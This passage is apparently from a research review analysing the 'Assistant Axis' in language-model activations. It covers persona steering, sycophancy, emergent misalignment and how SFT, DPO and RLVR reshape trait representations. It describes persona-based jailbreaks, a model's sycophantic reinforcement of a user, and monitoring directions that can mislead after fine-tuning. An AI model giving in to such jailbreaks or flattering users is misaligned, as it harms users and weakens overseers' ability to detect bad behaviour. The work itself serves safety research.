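The team used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main ways in which these vectors differ. PCA subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, then finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, if four characters have the vectors (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the squared entries add up to 32 in the first dimension and 2 in the second. The first component therefore runs along the first dimension and accounts for 32 ÷ 34, or 94%, of the variation. In the real data, accounting for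 70% of the variation required 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The result depends on which characters are on the list. If the example had 17 copies of each of the last two characters, the second dimension would have a total of 34 and become the first component. A list with more criminals and fewer spirits might likewise change a language model's first component.

In all three models, the first component had roles resembling the assistant at one end. To measure this more directly, the team collected another 1,200 answers with no role, using either no system prompt or an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". They then subtracted:

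Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component. The team still recommends computing the axis by subtraction because this match is not guaranteed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others.

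### What lies at each end

The table shows the five most extreme roles at each end of the first component.

| Model | Character end | Assistant end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

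Of these characters, only the trickster suggests deception, and none suggests flattery. Qwen's criminals stand out on the third component rather than the first. The hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler are at one end, and the caregiver, counsellor and healer are at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe this component as running from empathetic to blunt, but it looks closer to good versus bad than the first component does.

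If goodness were the main thing that set the assistant apart, it should lie near the caregivers. The team found that the default assistant's distance from the nearer end of the first component was only 3% of that component's range. On the other nine of the top ten components, the distance was 27% to 50% of the range.

The team also repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, and the first component of the traits has more moral content. In Llama it runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter, which is fairly close to an axis of toxicity. In Gemma and Qwen it runs from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial, and the edgy end in Gemma also includes whimsical and goofy. Self-control describes what the three models have in common better than virtue does.

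Deceptive, sycophantic and cruel are not among the traits that the paper's text and tables place on the axis, so their positions have to be inferred from similar traits:

- Transparent lies towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and enigmatic and subversive towards the other. Deception therefore probably lies towards the character end, although an enigmatic character need not be a liar.
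- Callous, the closest listed trait to cruel, stands out on Qwen's third trait component, opposite benevolent and forgiving. Its position on the first component could still be well away from the assistant.
- Sycophancy is the hardest to place, because a flatterer would share some of the supportive and diplomatic manner at Llama's assistant end.

### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

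Lu and colleagues tested whether a model far from the assistant end behaves worse. They had each model play one of the 275 roles in its first answer, then asked it a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The correlation between the first answer's position on the axis and the rate of harmful second answers was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

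Models near the assistant end of the axis rarely gave harmful answers, while those far from it varied widely in how often they did. The angel and demon personas were at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Models far from the assistant end can therefore behave badly, but their distance doesn't determine whether they do.

Steering towards the assistant end also made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character, such as a violent eco-extremist. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. A gentler intervention, which kept the model's position along the axis from falling below a threshold, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without hurting performance on tests of ability.

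These results are weaker evidence for a moral axis than they seem, because every jailbreak in the test works by assigning the model a character. Anything that stops the model from playing characters would reduce the harm, even if the axis had no moral content. In one example, a prompt cast Qwen as a human trafficker and asked how it found suitable targets. When steered towards the assistant, Qwen answered in the language of corporate recruitment but still mentioned identifying "individuals who may be vulnerable", so the answer's tone changed more than its harmfulness. This is only one selected answer, but a larger test could score tone and harmfulness separately.

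Some harmful behaviour at the character end is sycophantic rather than malicious. In a long conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen moved away from the assistant end and told a simulated user whose relatives were worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The team describes this as sycophantic reinforcement, and it did not happen when they limited the model's movement along the axis. This suggests that moving toward the character end can increase sycophancy as well as villainy, though the evidence is a few conversations.

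Models can also move away from the assistant end of the axis without becoming worse. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder in *Many Are My Names* to compare Gemma 3 4B's default assistant with four harmless characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. At the middle layer, the assistant shared 44 features with the characters but only 7 with invented stories. Role-play and stories both activated features for immersion in a scene, which Danilov and colleagues link to movement along the Assistant Axis. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated these features in the default assistant too, and its answers became theatrical. The experiment included no villains, so it could not have found a moral axis, but it does show that a model can become immersed in a scene without becoming bad.

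### The comparison in Gemma 2 27B

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a base model only for Gemma, one of the three models they studied. They ran the base model on answers written by the post-trained model. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models, and each role's vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The default assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

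The cosine of 0.99 is weak evidence that the characters stayed the same. The team defines role vectors as plain mean activations and subtracts their average only for PCA, so the vectors compared almost certainly include the large component that all text shares. As noted earlier, such a component can produce a cosine of 0.99 between vectors whose role-specific parts are unrelated. If the shared component is only five times as long as the role-specific part, the role-specific parts need a cosine of only 0.74 for the full vectors to reach 0.99. Subtracting each model's average role vector before the comparison would show how much the roles changed.

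The cosines between components do not have this problem, and they correspond to turns of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees. The second and third components may have changed less than this, because two components that account for similar amounts of variation can rotate within their shared plane when the data change slightly. Comparing the whole three-dimensional subspaces would avoid this.

A more serious limitation is that the post-trained model wrote the text. The comparison shows that the base model can distinguish the post-trained model's characters when it reads them, but it might organise characters differently when it writes them itself.

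The role lists appear to contain a labelling error, because the main text gives certain roles for post-trained Gemma and the appendix lists the same roles under the base model. This matters little here, since both versions have bohemian and bard at one end and engineer at the other. Anthropic's summary of the work says that the Assistant Axes from base models looked very similar to those from post-trained models, but the paper describes extracting a base-model axis only for Gemma.

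None of these figures shows whether bad characters moved closer to one another. The same data could be used to test this by comparing the cosines among the centred vectors for the demon, saboteur and narcissist before and after post-training. The merging hypothesis predicts that these cosines increase. The cosines among harmless characters would provide a baseline.

### Steering base models along the axis

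Lu and colleagues also tested what the axis does before post-training by taking it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions for each combination of opening and steering strength. Because the base models wrote their own text, this test avoids the main weakness of the Gemma comparison.

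When the models were steered towards the assistant, more of the speakers were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

The increase in kindness fits a partly moral axis, but the loss of pastors and spiritual healers does not. The test was also unlikely to detect villains, because few people would start describing a criminal career with "My job is to" and the judge model had no category for harmful purposes. It counted selfishness as neuroticism, along with anxiety and laziness. The team concludes that the axis largely comes from helpful and harmless human characters in pretraining. The results support the helpful part, but a test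 of harmlessness would need openings that a villain could plausibly complete.

### Role directions and sycophancy

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 60% of the time and Qwen 84%, while a model that ignored the user's opinion would choose it about 50% of the time. If sycophancy were one of the bad traits opposite the assistant, the default assistant should show little of it, and both rates should be close to 50%.

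The team then steered the models with ready-made role vectors from Lu's collection. Each vector is the role's mean activation minus the default assistant's, so adding it moves the model away from the assistant. They compared these with a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers. The table shows how much each vector changed the log odds of choosing the user's answer, which were 1.01 in Gemma and 3.00 in Qwen before steering.

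| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, reversed | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Assistant Axis | −0.38 | −2.41 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three critical roles had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is clearer because the effects of random vectors in Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.91, which put the critical roles only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Qwen still answered 16 factual questions correctly when the team steered it towards the Skeptic or the Judge, so those vectors did not simply make it contradict everything.

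Steering along the Assistant Axis also lowered sycophancy, by 1.5 standard deviations more than the random average in Gemma and 1.8 in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues do not specify which direction they steered. If they kept Lu's definition, their positive coefficients point towards the assistant. Sycophancy would then fall both when a model moves towards the assistant and when it moves away from the assistant towards a skeptic. Both effects cannot occur if sycophancy rises steadily as a model moves away from the assistant along a single axis.

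Every role vector had a cosine below 0.17, in absolute value, with the targeted sycophancy vector. Some of this separation may reflect token position, because the targeted vector came from the last token of the prompt and the role vectors came from whole answers. A role's name also does not reliably predict how steering towards it affects sycophancy. Steering towards the Scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from the Scientist reduced it.

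### Characters after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, provides another test. A model might become misaligned because it stops playing the assistant, because it starts playing a villain, or because all its characters become worse. If the axis ran from assistant to villain, moving away from the assistant would mean moving towards the villain.

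*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) separates the first two changes in Qwen2.5. It compared the shifts caused by fine-tuning on secure or insecure code with an alignment direction and a direction for a misaligned persona. In copies of the post-trained model, every shift pointed away from the alignment direction, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether the code was secure or insecure. The model moved towards the misaligned persona only when it was fine-tuned on insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the cosines were 0.11 to 0.15. Updating all the weights on insecure code moved the model away from the persona.

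Secure-code training with LoRA moved the model strongly against the alignment direction, but this shift had a cosine of about zero with the persona direction. The persona direction must therefore be at least 49 degrees from the reverse of the alignment direction. This is indirect evidence, because the alignment direction may differ from Lu's Assistant Axis. The persona direction accounts for only about 2% of the squared length of even the largest shift from insecure-code training.

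Copies of the base model moved less along the alignment direction and followed no consistent pattern, perhaps because they had less of an assistant character to lose.

Narrow fine-tuning also seems to shift most of a model's characters in the same direction, even in control models that stay aligned. In the more misaligned models, the default assistant tends to shift further than the other characters, but too few models were tested to be confident of this.

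Moving away from the assistant persona is still somewhat linked to worse behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning four models on three harmful datasets strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and assistant identity. Role-play and bad behaviour can evidently increase together, although a model can also lose alignment without moving towards the misaligned persona, as happened in secure-code training.

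### A test with heroes and villains

A simple example shows how an axis that is mostly about role-play could produce these results. Let the first coordinate measure an assistant-like manner and the second measure goodness. The assistant is at (10, 3), a hero at (0, 4) and a villain at (0, −4). The two characters average to (0, 0), so the Assistant Axis is (10, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with goodness. Along this axis, the hero scores about 1, the villain about −1 and the assistant more than 10, so both characters look far from the assistant, like Lu's angel and demon. But steering 10 units towards the assistant still raises goodness by almost 3 units, which could be enough to prevent some harmful answers.

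Researchers could check this by building one axis from heroes alone and another from villains alone. In the example, these axes are (10, −1) and (10, 7), with a cosine of 0.76. If the assistant were instead at (3, 4), like a hero with a slightly different manner, the axes would be (3, 0) and (3, 8), and their cosine would fall to 0.35. A high cosine would therefore mean that the axis mainly separates the assistant from characters of any kind.

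*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) comes close to this test. It replaced the full set of characters with five random roles from the far end of the published axis, and the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.83 with that axis. A high cosine was likely, though, because both directions contrast characters with the default assistant and the five roles were selected by their position on the published axis. The paper also did not sort the roles into good and bad.

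Running the hero and villain test on both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, with text from each, would show whether post-training adds moral content to the axis. If it does, the cosine between the hero and villain axes should be lower in the post-trained version. The evidence so far suggests that the axis separates the assistant from other characters, with a modest moral component that may already exist in the base model.

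## What supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each change

In controlled training runs on one base model, SFT changed the internal representation of sycophancy much more than DPO did. SFT therefore seems more capable of merging or separating the representations of bad traits. But the SFT runs involved far more training, and the experiments did not compare two bad traits. The evidence on reinforcement learning is even more limited, because it concerns the activation space as a whole and not any particular trait.

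### Three ways to change a behaviour

A post-trained model may flatter users less than its base model for several reasons. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues distinguish three of them. They assume that the chance of a behaviour depends mainly on a small subspace of the activations:

log-odds of the behaviour ≈ β · z + τ

Here z is the position of the activations within the subspace, β sets how strongly each coordinate of z affects the output, and τ is a constant that acts as a threshold. Post-training can move the subspace, so that the behaviour depends on different activations. It can also change z, so that the activations fall in the relevant part of the subspace more or less often, or change β or τ, so that the same position has more or less effect on the output. The team calls the first change rewriting and the other two reweighting.

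All three changes can have the same effect on behaviour. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, flattery depends only on the first, β is 1 and τ is −1. A typical prompt gives the activations (2, 0), so z is 2, the log-odds of flattery are βz + τ = 1, and its probability is 73%. That probability falls to 27% if post-training shifts the activations to (0, 0), lowers β to 0, or makes flattery depend on the second dimension instead.

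### SFT and DPO from the same base model

Public model pairs differ in too many ways to isolate one training stage, so the team trained its own models from Llama 3.1 8B. For each of two behaviours, sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck repeating the same text), they trained six models: two with SFT, two with DPO, and two with SFT followed by DPO. One model in each pair learned to show more of the behaviour and the other to show less. The paper calls the DPO runs "reward optimisation", but none of them used a reward model or an automatic checker.

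To find the sycophancy subspace, the researchers ran every model on the same 6,678 truthful and sycophantic replies to users' claims. They recorded the activations of neurons in each model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron has an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The researchers used a classifier to select the neurons that best identified sycophantic text (92 in the base model), then used PCA to find the subspace in which those neurons varied most.

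The table uses the overlap measure described earlier, where 1 means the subspace is the same as in the base model. The sycophancy score measures the model's preference for sycophantic replies over truthful ones.

| Training | Sycophancy: overlap with base | Sycophancy: mean angle | Sycophancy score | Repetition: overlap with base | Repetition: mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT towards the behaviour | 0.773 | 25° | 0.65 | 0.693 | 28° |
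| SFT away from it | 0.804 | 22° | 0.33 | 0.711 | 26° |
| DPO towards it | 0.938 | 10° | 0.47 | 0.960 | 4° |
| DPO away from it | 0.939 | 10° | 0.44 | 0.920 | 7° |
| SFT then DPO, towards it | 0.721 | 29° | 0.67 | 0.598 | 36° |
| SFT then DPO, away from it | 0.695 | 31° | 0.30 | 0.604 | 35° |

Across both behaviours, applying DPO directly to the base model left a mean overlap of 0.939 with the base model's subspace and a mean angle of 7.6°. SFT left a mean overlap of 0.745 and a mean angle of 25°. Applying DPO after SFT moved the subspace further from the base model's in all four cases.

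Much of the base model's sycophancy subspace remained after SFT. The paper's figures imply that these subspaces have 28 or 29 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size among 92 neurons would overlap by only about 0.31. The base model's subspace was still 81% to 97% as effective as the SFT models' own subspaces at separating sycophantic from truthful replies.

The representation of sycophancy also seems to persist through post-training in public models. Across ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, the same replies had a similar arrangement in both models' sycophancy subspaces, with an average correlation of 0.75 between best-matched coordinates. The average correlation was 0.48 for models from different families and 0.22 for randomly chosen neurons.

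A base model's subspace can become misleading after SFT. Wang and colleagues followed four pairs of truthful and sycophantic replies through models trained towards sycophancy. The SFT model could prefer the sycophantic reply more strongly while its activations moved away from the side that indicated sycophancy in the base model. Someone monitoring the SFT model with the base model's direction could have wrongly concluded that it had become less sycophantic.

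### Unequal amounts of training

The paper concludes that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour and that reward optimisation mainly reweights it. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the amount of training differed greatly between the two methods. In the sycophancy runs, SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's and ran for 120 or 360 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. With the optimiser used, the size of each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so SFT could have moved each weight about 40 to 120 times as far as DPO did.

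DPO from the base model also hardly changed the behaviour. The models trained towards and away from sycophancy scored 0.47 and 0.44, while the two SFT models scored 0.65 and 0.33. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO alone usually changed little on any measure, including how far the activations entered the subspace and how strongly steering along it affected the output. DPO may have preserved the geometry only because it had so little effect on the model.

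Even the small turn under DPO may be mostly measurement noise, because most of the apparent 10° turn was present before DPO could have had much effect. Six steps into training, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, the two sycophancy runs both had an overlap of 0.950 with the base model, although they were training in opposite directions. By step 60, the overlaps had fallen only to 0.938 and 0.939.

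Memorisation may explain part of the larger shift under SFT. The sycophancy training examples came from the same dataset as the replies used to measure the subspace, and SFT repeated its 3,480 examples about 4 times in one run and 13 times in the other. After the longer run, which trained the model to give truthful replies, its perplexity on truthful replies was 1.28, or a typical probability of 78% for each token. That is very high for text a model hasn't memorised. But memorisation can't explain the repetition results, because those SFT runs used at most about a tenth of their data and saw no example twice.

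The overlap figures for repetition may mainly reflect whether the classifier selected the same neurons in both models. It selected only 26 neurons in the base model, and the distances in the paper imply subspaces of 22 to 25 dimensions, which would include nearly everything those neurons do. Replacing one of 25 dimensions with a perpendicular one gives an overlap of 0.96 and a mean angle of 3.6°, and replacing two gives 0.92 and 7.2°. The two reported DPO results match these values almost exactly. A sparse classifier can easily swap one neuron for another that behaves similarly, so a different selection doesn't necessarily mean that training altered the representation.

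DPO had more effect when it followed SFT, which is the usual order in practice. With the same learning rate and 60 steps, it lowered the overlap with the base model by a further 0.05 to 0.11. In the run that trained against repetition, it also cut the probability that the model assigned to repetitive text from 0.92 to 0.60. In Olmo 3, steering with the base model's evil and sycophantic vectors lost more of its effect during DPO than during the reinforcement learning that followed. Preference optimisation therefore does not always leave a behaviour's representation in place. A fairer comparison of SFT and DPO would run DPO for longer, stop SFT earlier, and measure both models once their behaviour had changed by the same amount.

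### Room to merge or separate traits

If two trait directions each turn by 25°, the angle between them can change by up to 50°, compared with about 15° if each turns by 7.6°. On these figures, SFT could change the angle between traits more than DPO could, either bringing them closer together or moving them further apart. This estimate is rough because the reported angles are averages over all the dimensions of a subspace, and a single trait direction may turn by more or less.

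A trait direction can also rotate within a fixed subspace. In the simple model from the first section, each trait direction is the sum of a shared component and a trait-specific one. If the shared component grows from half the length of the specific ones to twice their length, the cosine between two trait directions rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though each direction still combines the same two components. Wang and colleagues would count this as reweighting, so their results would not rule out trait directions merging under DPO even if the DPO model's overlap with the base model were perfect.

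The experiments don't establish how SFT or DPO affects separation, because none of them compared two bad traits with each other. The paper describes a test of whether the repetition subspace could detect sycophancy and whether the sycophancy subspace could detect repetition, but it gives no results. Even with results, the test would provide little evidence about an axis from assistant to villain, since a model stuck in a loop is malfunctioning rather than behaving badly.

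Researchers could still use the models trained away from sycophancy by having them read a fixed set of deceptive and toxic answers, then computing all three trait directions. If discouraging one bad trait moves the directions for the others towards its own, the cosines between the directions should rise in these models but not in the models trained away from repetition.

### Effective rank after each stage

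Merging several traits onto one axis reduces the number of dimensions they occupy, so it might seem that the dimensionality of the whole activation space would reveal it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along the *i*th principal axis. If four axes have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one axis has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

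The team computed the effective rank of the last layer's activations at the final token of each text, for each post-training stage of Tülu 3.1 8B. This model was built on the same base model that Wang and colleagues used. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR, the stage in which an automatic checker scores the answers.

The model's answers also seemed to become less varied during RLVR. After 2,400 steps, it did better than the DPO model it started from on a set of competition maths problems when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. RLVR had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could often solve, but the model had lost some rarer solutions. A checker for maths answers doesn't reward politeness or penalise flattery, so this loss of variety need not have involved bad traits.

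Li and colleagues suggest that DPO raises the effective rank because it resembles contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell positive examples from negative ones and tends to increase the effective rank in image models. But separating preferred answers from rejected ones doesn't require separating different kinds of rejected answer. The representations of lies and insults could move closer together while both moved away from those of honest, civil answers, and the effective rank could still rise.

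Merging a few traits would also barely change the effective rank. Suppose 100 axes each have 1% of the variance, and three of them represent deception, sycophancy and toxicity. If post-training moves all the variance of those three onto one axis, the traits merge completely, but the effective rank falls only from 100 to about 97. A few new formats or subjects in the training data could easily hide a change that small.

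Directions with little variance can strongly affect behaviour while contributing little to the effective rank. Li and colleagues showed this in pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the ten axes with the most variance left accuracy on a science quiz almost unchanged, at 0.97. Keeping only those ten axes reduced it to 0.16, below chance for a four-option quiz. A trait direction could lie mostly along low-variance axes and rotate a long way without changing the effective rank much.

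The dimensionality of a narrower set of activations can also change differently from that of the whole space. In Reblitz-Richardson's Olmo 3 results, described earlier, the number of effective dimensions for moral content stayed constant through SFT. Such measurements on morally relevant text are more direct evidence about the merging hypothesis than the effective rank of the whole space.

### Toxicity under DPO

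In *A mechanistic understanding of alignment algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how DPO reduces toxicity. They attributed the reduction to lower activity in a few "toxic neurons", whose output vectors push the model towards abusive words. On their account, DPO leaves these neurons in the model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They used DPO to train four pretrained models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then tested them on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text. To isolate the toxic neurons' contribution, they set only those neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output, scored from 0 to 1 by a separate classifier.

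| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model, but only 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee's explanation therefore fits GPT-2 Medium better than the larger models, though it is incomplete even there.

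Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small changes spread across the network. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on each original model and measured how much each neuron's output contributed to the probe's reading. Some neurons that raised the reading became less active, and some that lowered it became more active. Together, these changes reproduced all of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and about 85% of it in Llama. These high figures are less surprising given that the team had selected every neuron whose change lowered the reading, about half of all MLP neurons. Most of the remaining neurons changed in ways that raised the reading, so DPO's overall effect was the difference between two large, opposing sets of changes.

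Tiny changes can add up to a large effect if they all go in the same direction. If 250,000 neurons each lower the toxicity reading by one unit, the total falls by 250,000 units, whereas changes equally likely to raise or lower it would typically shift the total by only about 500. The researchers used this principle to imitate DPO without any training. In Llama, they adjusted 55% of the MLP neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction lowered the toxicity reading. Toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text much less than DPO did, but the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared somewhat fewer words with the originals.

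DPO does not seem to remove the toxic components. Each neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original version, so a neuron that pushed the model towards abuse before DPO would still do so if it became active. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the model's toxic capabilities and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. The nearly unchanged output vectors support the first claim well, but the second is more speculative because their experiments reduced toxicity in the original models and did not try to restore it after DPO.

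The original model's toxicity direction was enough to imitate DPO, so lowering toxicity doesn't require a new direction for bad behaviour in general. But the training pairs penalised only toxicity, whereas the merging hypothesis is about training that penalises several traits at once. The team didn't compute a new toxicity direction after DPO or compare it with directions for other traits.

Toxicity may not be a single trait. In GPT-2 Medium, the output vectors of the most toxic neurons varied along several directions, and the top three corresponded to different sets of toxic words. One neuron could push towards toxicity along one of these directions and away from it along another. A study that represents toxicity with one vector could therefore miss changes in how hate speech, threats and swearing relate to one another, and in how each relates to deception.
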